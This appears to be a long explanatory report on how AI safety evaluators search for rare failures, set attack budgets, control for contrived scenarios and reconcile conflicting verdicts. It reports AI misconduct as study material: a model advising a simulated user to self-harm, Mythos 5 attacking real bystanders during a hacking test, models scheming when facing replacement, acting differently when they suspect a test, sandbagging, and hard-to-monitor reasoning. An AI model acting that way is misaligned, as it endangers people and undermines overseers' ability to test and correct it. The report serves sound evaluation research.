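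The target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The investigator tried to make it support 3,600 false statements based on common misconceptions and show 3,804 behaviours taken from a manual of mental disorders. With 25 prompts per item, it succeeded on 85 percent of the false statements and 81 percent of the behaviours. With 75 prompts, it succeeded on 93 percent of the false statements. As with attack success rates, an item counts as a success if a single prompt works, so these figures don't measure how often a user would encounter such behaviour.

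Most of this success required little optimization. After only the first stage of training, the investigator succeeded on 82 percent of the false statements and 76 percent of the disorders. Some of the successes are also debatable. One false statement was that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a first-person story by someone who had just been bitten, and the target continued it. Li and colleagues count this as a hallucination, but many readers would call it fiction. The judge was the same model as the target, which makes an independent check more important.

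An investigator's strength also depends on which model it trained against. In a separate experiment with 50 harmful requests, prompts from an investigator trained against the small Llama model worked for all 50 requests on that model and for 98 percent on a larger Llama model, but for only 26 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lower figure doesn't show that Claude was safer, because nobody had trained an investigator against it.

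### The propensity bound

Training an investigator by trial and error stalls if the behaviour is so rare that it never comes up during training. To address this, Transluce, a non-profit research lab that took part in the work on investigators, has since developed the propensity bound. According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, this is a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language.

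*Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about this research, explains that the method draws responses from a separate "proposal" model. The general mathematics of such a bound is simple. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the chance that the target gives response y, q(y) the chance that the proposal model gives it, and s(y) a judge's score between 0 and 1. Then:

log(target's average score) ≥ average of [log s(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)] over the proposal model's responses

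Suppose that two of the target's possible responses to a prompt are harmful, each scoring 1, and that the target gives each of them once in a million times. The true average score is 2 in a million. The bound is 1 in a million if the proposal model always writes the first harmful response, and it equals the true average if the proposal model writes each of them half the time. An evaluator who sampled from the target would need about 500,000 responses to see a harmful one, while the investigator can work on improving the bound from the start.

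The left side of the formula is an average over the target's responses to one prompt. Because the bound serves as a reward for the investigator, it is computed on prompts that the investigator writes. A high value proves that the target has a substantial tendency to behave this way on those prompts, but it doesn't show how often real users write anything similar. A low value is inconclusive, because the proposal model may have missed the relevant responses.

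The investigators aim for realistic prompts, and some of the results are disturbing. In one case from the talk, the investigator played an anxious and depressed user, and the model Qwen advised the user to injure themselves.

### The dispute over contrived scenarios

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares much of the research on AI misconduct to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers overinterpreted a few striking exchanges with apes they had taught to sign. The paper argues that research on scheming AI also relies on anecdotes, often lacks clear hypotheses and proper controls, and uses scenarios that lead the model towards the misconduct.

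The discussion of the online post *Automation collapse* includes a related argument that a prompt found by searching can expose a real failure and still be weak evidence of intentional misalignment. Suppose an evaluator searches until some prompt makes a model resist being shut down. The model may have a general tendency to protect itself. It may also be that the right wording can get a language model to do almost anything, and self-protection was just what the evaluator searched for.

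The experiment with mental disorders illustrates the second possibility. The investigator got a small Llama model to show about four fifths of the behaviours from the manual, but nobody would conclude that the model has most known mental disorders. If the same search had made it sound hungry for power, that would be equally weak evidence that it has a lasting desire for power. An evaluator could check for this problem by running the same search for a trait that nobody suspects and comparing how many attempts the two searches take.

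Without proper controls, researchers can even find an effect that doesn't exist, a problem that Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. In a hypothetical example, researchers write 50 versions of a scenario in which the model faces replacement. The model misbehaves 2 percent of the time in every version, with or without the threat. If the researchers run each version 20 times, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one version produces two or more cases of misconduct, a rate of 10 percent or higher. They keep that version, remove the threat and run it 20 more times. The most likely result is zero cases, and they conclude that the threat caused the misconduct. Rerunning the version with the threat would probably have revealed the mistake.

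To reduce this problem, the AISI researchers tested each revision of their settings on randomly chosen models and conditions, rather than only on the combination most likely to produce misconduct. They then varied 12 factors independently across 23 models and 628,653 runs. Six factors were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a model that pursues a goal and considers the consequences of its actions. These included a threat of replacement, a conflict between the model's goals and people's, and human review of the model's actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to act independently.

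The study measures each factor's effect as an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (odds of misconduct with the factor) ÷ (odds of misconduct without it)

A rise from 1 to 2 percent and a rise from 33 to 50 percent both give an odds ratio of about 2. Odds ratios therefore make it easier to compare effects between a setting where misconduct is rare and one where it is common.

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, from goal conflicts, and from instructions about acting independently or avoiding actions people would disapprove of. Where goals and goal conflicts had a clear effect, they increased misconduct 92 percent of the time, so the result doesn't depend on one peculiar scenario. Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what all 12 factors explained together, and more capable models did not behave more strategically.

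Whether the misconduct would achieve anything made little difference to the models' behaviour. This is some evidence that they were not calculating consequences, although the researchers acknowledge that they signalled this factor more subtly than the threats and goal conflicts. More capable models tended to react more strongly to goal conflicts, but this may have an innocent explanation. The effect was especially large for recent Claude models in a setting where the user wanted to send an urgent email. The models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending it, which counted as misconduct.

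These controls address much of the criticism about causes, but they don't make the scenarios natural. Järviniemi and colleagues still chose settings because they produced misconduct, and they say it is unclear how well their results carry over to ordinary use.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) addresses leading scenarios more directly by removing the hints in steps. In the easiest version, a note points the model to the harmful action. The next version omits the note, so the model has to work out the action from the facts. In the hardest, the model also has to open its messages to find those facts. The model can always take a harmless action instead. If the misconduct persists without the hints, the wording of the scenario is a less likely cause. The scoring rule also matters in these experiments, because the model sometimes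 attempts the harmful action early in a run and later refuses.

A real incident weakens the objection that models misbehave only because they recognize that the scenario is simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

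### Why evaluators search for rare failures

The main argument for searching is that ordinary testing can't find rare failures. Pernice and Aranguri point out in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that harmful behaviour that occurs once in a million runs will rarely appear in tests but will almost certainly appear after release. Forecasts can estimate how common such failures are, but a developer who wants to fix one needs an example.

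For many of these failures, the model's intentions hardly matter. Advice to self-harm can injure a user whether or not the model has any lasting desire to hurt people. It matters more whether a real user could plausibly write a prompt that triggers the failure. A failure found with a prompt full of gibberish, or a scenario with 12 increasingly desperate executives, is weak evidence that a real user could trigger it.

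Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of user queries instead of individual prompts. They look for categories general enough to occur in real use but specific enough to make the model violate its developer's description of how it should behave. A single optimized prompt may work because of one odd phrase, but if a model fails across a whole category of queries, users are much more likely to run into the problem.

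### Planting misconduct to test the auditor

Evaluators can measure how well a search finds misconduct by planting some in a model and checking whether the search finds it. *AuditBench* (2026) does this with models that have hidden behaviours. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools. Because the researchers know each model's hidden behaviour, they can calculate how often the agent identifies it.

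Some of the tools need only the model's text. With one, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue, which can draw out statements it would otherwise avoid. With another, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, where it may reveal something it hides when answering as an assistant. Other tools read the model's activations, or change them to push the model towards revealing its behaviour. The auditor can also give a helper model a hint about what to look for, have it write a varied set of prompts, and get back all the responses.

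In this design, the auditor and the models stay the same while the tools change, so a difference in success can be attributed to the tools. But sixteen runs per model is a small sample. If the auditor succeeds in 8 of them, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 75 percent, so detecting a modest difference between two sets of tools requires results from many models.

As with other planted failures, a high score shows only that an auditor can find the kinds of behaviour that researchers plant. The auditor also needs to be tested on models without planted failures, because its success rate on models that have them doesn't measure false positives like those in AISI's sandbagging game.

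### Models that suspect a test

Models may behave differently if they suspect that a scenario is artificial. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's article on the research, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

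A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's audit used a stricter measure, which combined readings of the model's internal activity with a judge. By this measure, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it became better or worse.

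That effect can matter more than the number of suspicious runs. In a constructed example, a model misbehaves in 0.1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 5 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of the evaluator's runs, the measured rate is:

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 5% ≈ 0.3%

If the model suspects a test in only 5 percent of ordinary use, the rate there is about 4.8 percent, 16 times the 0.3 percent measured in the search. A longer search of the same kind would make the 0.3 percent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 4.8 percent.

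Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may treat a dramatic scenario as a story and play the villain. Järviniemi and colleagues list stronger role-playing among the reasons their results might not apply to real use. An evaluator who makes a scenario more extreme to provoke misconduct may therefore learn more about how the model behaves in fiction.

It isn't clear how to write scenarios that arouse less suspicion. Järviniemi and colleagues measured what made three Claude 4.5 models say, without prompting, that they might be in a test. Goal conflicts and threats to the model at most roughly doubled the odds that a model would mention a test, though the researchers had expected these to be the main giveaways because the scenarios often discussed them at length. Subtler details, such as whether anyone would review the model's actions, had effects of similar size.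 Adding realistic but irrelevant material made a modest difference, and only for two of the three models.

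## How to choose the strength of a search

Evaluators have four main rules for deciding how hard to search. They can match the effort of a realistic attacker, which is the best way to find out whether that attacker would succeed today. They can exceed that effort by a margin, to allow for attackers who are stronger than expected or who become stronger later. They can search until the results stop changing, which shows roughly the most a model can do, provided the results do level off. Or they can give every model the same search budget, which suits rankings and tracking progress from year to year.

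However, two searches with equal budgets may not be equally strong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the strength of an attack depends on the defence, because a defence may happen to block one method and not another.

### Matching a realistic attacker

Shah and colleagues want tests to show what a model can do with about as much elicitation as a motivated bad actor would use. An evaluator could be more cautious and put in more effort than any likely attacker, with an expert's hour counting for more than a novice's. Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort for improving safety, but they consider the right amount of elicitation an open question.

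To match attackers, an evaluator first has to describe them. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists three ways they differ: skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject, and access to compute. Subject knowledge helps people write good prompts and recognize good answers. If a biologist writes the prompts for a test about novices, the result will probably exaggerate what novices could do.

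Evaluators can't match every attacker's resources. A government, for example, may have a private database of software vulnerabilities. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills, suggests compensating by requiring safeguards at a lower score.

A search that only matches the effort of one attacker is also too weak if there are many attackers. Suppose each attempt on a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and each attacker makes 300 attempts. One attacker has a 3 percent chance of succeeding. If 100 attackers try independently, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and that person can publish the method.

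The EU code of practice, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, commits companies to elicitation that is at least state of the art and at least equal to what the relevant attackers could manage. Companies must also test the model with tools and software that match what it is likely to have in ordinary use. How thoroughly they test their safeguards depends on how much their case for release relies on them.

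The code doesn't specify a number of attempts or tokens, but it is more concrete about resources. Evaluators should have enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Most tests should be given at least 20 business days. Signing the code is voluntary, but according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, companies have an incentive to sign because EU regulators will assume that those following the code comply with the AI Act.

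### Margins for falling costs and released weights

A search that matches today's attackers may be too weak next year, because compute gets cheaper and people find better techniques. If an attacker's spending stays the same, the margin needed to keep up with falling prices is:

margin = 2^(months the test must cover ÷ months for prices to halve)

Suppose prices halve every six months. A developer who retests a model every six months needs to search with twice the attacker's present budget. A developer who releases the weights and expects people to use the model for three years needs 2⁶, or 64, times the attacker's present budget. The open model needs the larger margin because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a developer who keeps the weights can add safeguards or withdraw the model after a bad retest. The objection that searching harder than the attacker is wasteful is therefore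 much stronger for a closed model than for an open one.

Open-weight models are also a reason to test closed models with a stronger search than today's attackers could manage. In July 2026 AISI reported that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If this continues, a hacking skill that only closed models have today will be available within a year in open-weight models, whose safeguards can be removed. Governments and companies need to learn about such a skill before then.

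A developer can also apply the margin to the threshold instead of the search. Shah and colleagues describe developers who set a safety buffer, measured in months or in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The developer acts when tests suggest that a model is within this buffer of a dangerous level. The buffer may have to be large, because one new technique could use up a buffer of four times the effective compute. AISI's protocol cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would have.

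This kind of margin needs no extra runs, but it requires estimating how much a stronger search would add. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) accepts such estimates as an alternative to eliciting a model's full capability, for example if the evaluator can extrapolate from past improvements in elicitation. It also warns that elicitation techniques change so quickly that it is hard to verify whether a search was sufficient.

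### What companies promise and what they report

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company gave reasons to expect its elicitation to match that of potential attackers. Another was whether it explained how it allows for later improvements from fine-tuning, tools and similar methods, for instance with a safety margin.

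| Company | Elicitation matched to attackers | Allowance for later improvements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere, Magic, Naver, xAI | 0% | 0% |

Scores on all 65 criteria ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledge that they need to match realistic attackers, and they list some methods but give no quantities. Microsoft also promises to retest its models at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools. Stelling and colleagues graded only written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests.

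A California law, SB-53, gives some of these commitments legal force. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. It is also hard to violate a commitment that doesn't specify any numbers.

Test reports show a similar divide. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation for one model each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described several methods. The comparison found no mention of elicitation from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. It also found none from Meta for Llama 4, although Meta had scored 50 percent for its written commitment.

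The three companies that did report their methods allowed different numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave GPT-5 12 attempts at hacking challenges, while Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 in its hacking tests. If one success counts as solving a task, an agent with a 5 percent chance per attempt solves it 46 percent of the time with 12 attempts and 92 percent of the time with 50. Results scored this way therefore can't be used to rank the two models.

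### Testing a search with planted failures

An evaluator who knows little about the attackers can still measure what a search can find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers who attack image classifiers, recommended building deliberately broken models and checking that the attack succeeds on them. Zimmermann and colleagues developed this idea into a standard test.

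Their test concerns adversarial inputs, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers had proposed hundreds of defences, usually reporting that an attack had found few such inputs. Most of the published defences later failed against stronger attacks. The original attacks had been too weak, but readers could not easily tell.

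Zimmermann and colleagues modify the defended classifier so that an adversarial input is certain to exist:

1. They keep the whole classifier except its last layer.
2. They make many altered copies of a picture. Some copies are well within the amount of change that the attacker is allowed, and others are exactly at the limit.
3. They train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. The modified classifier now gives the original picture one label and the copies at the limit another, so every copy at the limit is an adversarial input.
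4. They run the original attack on the modified classifier and record whether it finds any adversarial input.

They repeat this for many pictures, and an attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95 percent of them. Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed the test. In one of those 11, the attack succeeded on only 4 percent of the pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues corrected a mistake in its code and let the attack run for more steps. It then succeeded on every picture in the test. Against the original defence, the corrected attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from about 60 percent to 1 percent or less.

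The other two evaluations passed although they were also flawed. One used a good attack with the wrong settings. The attack pushed the classifier away from its own answer instead of the correct one, so when the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The modified classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures, so the test could not reveal this problem. In the other evaluation, the planted inputs were so easy to find that random changes succeeded more than 75 percent of the time.

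Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, to avoid planted inputs that are too easy. The evaluator then compares the attack with random changes. If random changes do almost as well, passing means little. Without this comparison, an evaluator could get almost any attack to pass by making the test easy enough.

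A failed test undermines the claim that there was nothing to find, but any failures the attack has already found still count. Four of the improved attacks failed the test but still broke the defences they targeted.

Researchers have since planted faults in language models, as in AISI's sandbagging game and AuditBench. These tests are harder to design because nobody has an equally simple way to guarantee a realistic hidden motive.

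### Setting a budget with a planted failure

Planted failures can also help an evaluator choose a number of attempts. Suppose the evaluator plants a fault that each attempt exposes with a probability of 1 in 100, and wants a 95 percent chance of finding it. The number of attempts n must satisfy:

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So the search needs 299 attempts. The evaluator also runs it on an acceptable reference model that fails once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of wrongly rejecting this model is 1 − 0.9999²⁹⁹, or about 3 percent. By these two measures, 299 looks like a good number of attempts.

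But this assumes that natural faults are as easy to find as the planted one. A researcher may plant a fault with an obvious trigger, while an equally serious natural fault appears only with unusual wording. The table shows what happens if natural faults are harder to find.

| Chance that one attempt exposes the natural fault | Chance of finding it in 299 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance | Chance of wrongly failing the reference model with that many attempts |
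|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, like the planted fault | 95% | 299 | 3% |
| 1 in 500 | 45% | 1,497 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 | 26% |

If the natural fault is ten times harder to find, the evaluator believes that the search misses 5 percent of such faults when it misses 74 percent. A larger budget fixes this but makes false alarms more common. For faults that are tolerable when rare enough, the evaluator can require two failures before failing a model. With about 4,750 attempts, this rule still catches the 1-in-1,000 fault 95 percent of the time and wrongly fails the reference model only 8 percent of the time. The rule is inappropriate for harms so grave that one failure is unacceptable.

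If a search never includes the kind of input that triggers a fault, it will miss that fault at any budget, so planting several kinds of fault at several levels of difficulty is better. Evaluators also need many planted faults to measure a search's detection rate. If a search finds all of 20 independently planted faults, the lower bound on its detection rate, at 95 percent confidence, is only 86 percent. To raise that bound to 95 percent, the search must find all of 59 planted faults.

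### When to stop

Evaluators should choose a stopping rule before they start. Otherwise they can stop early if they hope for a pass, or continue until something goes wrong if they hope for a fail.

A fixed number of runs meets this requirement but can waste compute. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents AISI's program optstop, which decides during a test whether more runs are worthwhile. It keeps a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a chosen probability, 97 percent by default. It stops if either of two conditions holds:

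- **Precision.** The interval is narrower than a limit set in advance. With a limit of 5 percentage points, the estimate is accurate to within about 2.5 points either way.
- **Stabilization.** The interval has almost stopped shrinking, so further runs would add little.

The program applies these rules to repeated runs of one task and to whole groups of tasks. The tasks must come in random order, because otherwise an estimate based on the first few could reflect only the easy ones.

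Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings with about 200 tasks each and ten runs per task. Optstop would have saved between 57 and 97 percent of the runs. Its scores differed from those of the full tests by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that the savings may be smaller if the evaluator plans fewer runs.

Stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, since a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for. If the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit. The nine settings did not test this safeguard, because even the lowest success rate was about 5 percent, but Pilditch tested it separately.

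A search can produce a precise estimate and still miss a rare success. In a simplified calculation with independent attempts and no prior expectation about the success rate, a limit of 5 points would end a search after about 80 attempts without a success. With the safeguard, the search would continue to about 420. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would have a 92 percent chance of no success in 80 attempts and a 66 percent chance of none in 420. Optstop uses a more complicated model, so its figures would differ. An evaluator looking for rare events should base the minimum number of attempts on the rarest event that matters, as in the example with 299 attempts.

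Optstop also limits only the number of runs, not the number of tokens in each. A score can stabilize at a small token cap and still rise with a larger one, so a stable score is different from the plateau that defines a minimum informative budget. The two methods work well together because an evaluator who cuts 57 percent of the runs can give each remaining run 2.3 times as many tokens with the same compute.

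### Different claims need different searches

For misuse, the evaluator should base the search budget on what an attacker would have, plus a margin that depends on how long the verdict has to last. The search should also use the access an attacker would have. For a closed model, that usually means sending requests through the normal safeguards, though giving the evaluator extra access can make up for a smaller budget. For a model with published weights, the search should include fine-tuning.

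When evaluating a capability, the best rule is to search until the results plateau or, if the evaluator lacks the resources for that, to run the largest feasible search and add a margin. The same rule applies when evaluating whether a model would be able to scheme against its developers.

When an evaluator measures propensity, a strong enough push can create the behaviour being measured, so more pressure is not necessarily better. The evaluator would do better to match the expected conditions of use and spend the budget on many varied runs, then raise the pressure in steps and publish the misconduct rate at each step. The EU code's requirement to match the expected use context suits this purpose better than its requirement to match attackers, unless the concern is that attackers will provoke the misconduct.

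An evaluator who reads a model's internals has no attacker whose strength the search should match. A more flexible probe or map can also find things that aren't there, so controls should limit how flexible the tool is. A suitable tool detects a planted property, finds little in null models, and still works on new kinds of input. If several tools do equally well, the simplest is the safest choice.

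### What to report

Readers can interpret a verdict only if they know how the evaluator searched. The table shows what a report might contain for an invented red-teaming test that uses the 2,995-attempt budget.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Budget | 2,995 attempts, with the stopping rule fixed in advance |
| Access | Text requests only, with all safeguards active |
| Objective | Usable instructions for any of 50 listed harms |
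| Judge | A language model, with its misses and false alarms measured against human labels |
| Controls | Found 57 of 60 planted faults with a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt, and failed 16 of 60 acceptable reference models |
| Curve | Share of the 50 harms obtained after 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 2,995 attempts |

The controls show that a pass would be fairly strong evidence against faults of the planted kind. A fail would be weaker evidence of a bad model, because more than a quarter of the acceptable models failed too.

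The whole curve is more useful than its last point because readers may have different attackers in mind, from a casual user to a criminal group. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends that evaluators who use several attacks take the result of the most successful one for each input. This is realistic because an attacker can choose a different method for each target.

Evaluators should also report the methods that didn't work. AISI's elicitation protocol tells researchers to record negative as well as positive results, which keeps others from repeating the same work. It also lets readers see whether evaluators tried ten methods or only one before reporting a low score. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends giving independent reviewers the transcripts of individual runs, so they can see whether an agent failed because the task was too hard or because its tools were broken.

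## How to reconcile verdicts that conflict

When two evaluators reach opposite verdicts on the same model, a reader who knows how each of them searched can usually find out why:

1. Restate each verdict together with its search. "The model is safe" might become "with one attempt per request, a red team got harmful replies to 1 of 200 requests".
2. Ask whether the restated claims can both be true. A failure can exist and still be rare, and a model can have a dangerous skill that its safeguards block.
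3. If the claims describe the same quantity at different budgets, place them on one curve.
4. If they don't fit one curve, rerun both searches with the same budget, access and objective.
5. Check the judges on a shared sample of outputs, and run both searches on the same planted failures and null models.
6. Work out which part of the curve matters for the decision at hand.

Relabelling old outputs usually costs less than new runs, so it can make sense to check the judges before rerunning anything. Many conflicts are resolved before that point. The dispute over metamers, for example, is mostly resolved at the second step, because the two groups had given their searches different objectives.

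The first step, working out what each verdict claims, is often the hardest. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. If a company says only that risk is "low", a critic first has to guess what would count as disagreeing.

### A ranking that reverses

In a constructed example, model A always fails on 5 percent of harmful requests and never on the rest. Model B fails on each harmful request once in 1,000 attempts on average. If an attack counts as successful when at least one of K attempts at a request succeeds, the attack success rate is 5 percent for A at any K and 1 − 0.999^K for B.

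| Attempts per request (K) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 51 | 5% | 4.97% |
| 52 | 5% | 5.07% |
| 100 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 63% |

The curves cross at K = ln 0.95 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 51.3, so B looks safer than A up to 51 attempts and less safe from 52. A laboratory that makes one attempt per request will report that B is 50 times safer than A, while one that makes 1,000 will report that A is almost 13 times safer than B. These results no longer conflict once both laboratories state how many attempts they made per request. The second laboratory can confirm this without new runs by checking how often its first attempts succeeded.

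Casual users ask only once, so the top row applies to them. If 1,000 of them each make one harmful request, about 50 will get a harmful reply from A and one will get it from B. A determined attacker who wants one particular thing and can try 1,000 times has a 5 percent chance of getting it from A and a 63 percent chance of getting it from B.

But that assumes the attacker wants one particular harmful thing. If any of 20 different harmful things would do, asking A once for each gives a 64 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20), while doing the same with B gives 2 percent. Against this attacker, A remains the worse model until the attacker has made about 1,025 attempts in total. So the threat model has to specify what the attacker would settle for as well as how long they would keep trying.

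The curves also suggest different repairs for A and B. A limit of 20 attempts per account would give a picky attacker with one account only a 2 percent chance against B, though using three accounts would raise it to almost 6 percent. The limit would not help A, but A fails on the same requests every time, so its developer can find the failures in the test set with a single pass and train the model to refuse those requests.

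### Conflicts that come from the judge

In late 2024, government AI institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same mathematics problems on the same model and got different results. According to the online post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, they debugged their tests together and found that they had extracted answers from the model's output differently and set different token limits. Evaluators should find it even easier to disagree about whether a reply is harmful, since mathematics problems at least have a right answer.

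OpenAI and Anthropic had this problem in the summer of 2025, when each company tested the safety of the other's released models. One of OpenAI's tests used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations designed to get past the safeguards. An automated judge rated the attempts, and the score measured how well a model resisted the most harmful tenth. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI (2025) reviewed many of the errors by hand and concluded that the judge's mistakes explained most of the gap.

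In one case, a landlord asked how to conceal discrimination against certain tenants. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for screening tenants, and the judge marked this as a failure. The judge made such mistakes more often on the Claude models. The choice of score probably made them more damaging, because a harmless reply rated as harmful is likely to fall in the worst tenth. The judge also raised some false alarms on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but the review left no doubt that these two models were easier to jailbreak.

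Another of OpenAI's tests involved a harder search for failures in OpenAI's own models than in Claude. Human red-teamers had found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed those prompts on Claude. Claude did slightly better than o3, as one would expect if the prompts exploited weaknesses specific to OpenAI's models. To make the searches equal, the red-teamers would have to spend as long attacking Claude. OpenAI warns against treating the results as an exact comparison.

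The two companies also seem to disagree about o4-mini. OpenAI found it strongly robust to the jailbreak attempts. Anthropic found it more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). These findings are compatible because OpenAI applied a library of known tricks to forbidden questions, while Anthropic used simulated scenarios. A model may recognize a standard trick and still help with a harmful request that looks like part of an ordinary job.

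### Verdicts before and after safeguards

Some conflicts come from testing a model with and without its safeguards. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the research organization FAR.AI argues that companies should report both results, and illustrates this with four older models. Because FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, it measured the models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. It then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests and recorded how often the models complied.

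| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

FAR.AI set thresholds of 60 percent for knowledge and 20 percent for compliance, which it admits are arbitrary. By these thresholds, o1 is dangerous on knowledge but safe on compliance. Compliance matters more for judging the risk from someone who can only send o1 requests through OpenAI's servers, while knowledge matters more if someone steals the weights and can train the refusals away.

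The compliance rate and the result without safeguards are also connected. AISI's testers used universal jailbreaks to get answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A low compliance rate therefore shows what a weak search finds, and the result without safeguards is roughly what a search would find with strong enough attacks.

When FAR.AI compared the companies' own reports, Anthropic had published only results from "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3.5, and Google only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. OpenAI had published both kinds for o1. Anthropic's and Google's figures therefore came from opposite conditions and were not directly comparable.

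### Agreement for different reasons

Verdicts that agree can hide a conflict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. The argument rests on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

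Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In Mayo's terms, they doubted that the claim about misalignment had passed a severe test.

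A calculation with invented numbers shows why the reasons matter. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, to be capable enough, and to get past its safeguards:

| | Misaligned | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's estimate | 2% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer's estimate | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |

The developer and the reviewer both rate this model's risk as low. If both then estimate a 50 percent chance that the next model is capable enough, the developer's risk estimate stays at 0.1 percent while the reviewer's rises to 5 percent. Anyone who had recorded only the shared verdict of "low" would not expect this disagreement.

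The reviewers' access to evidence also affected their view. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

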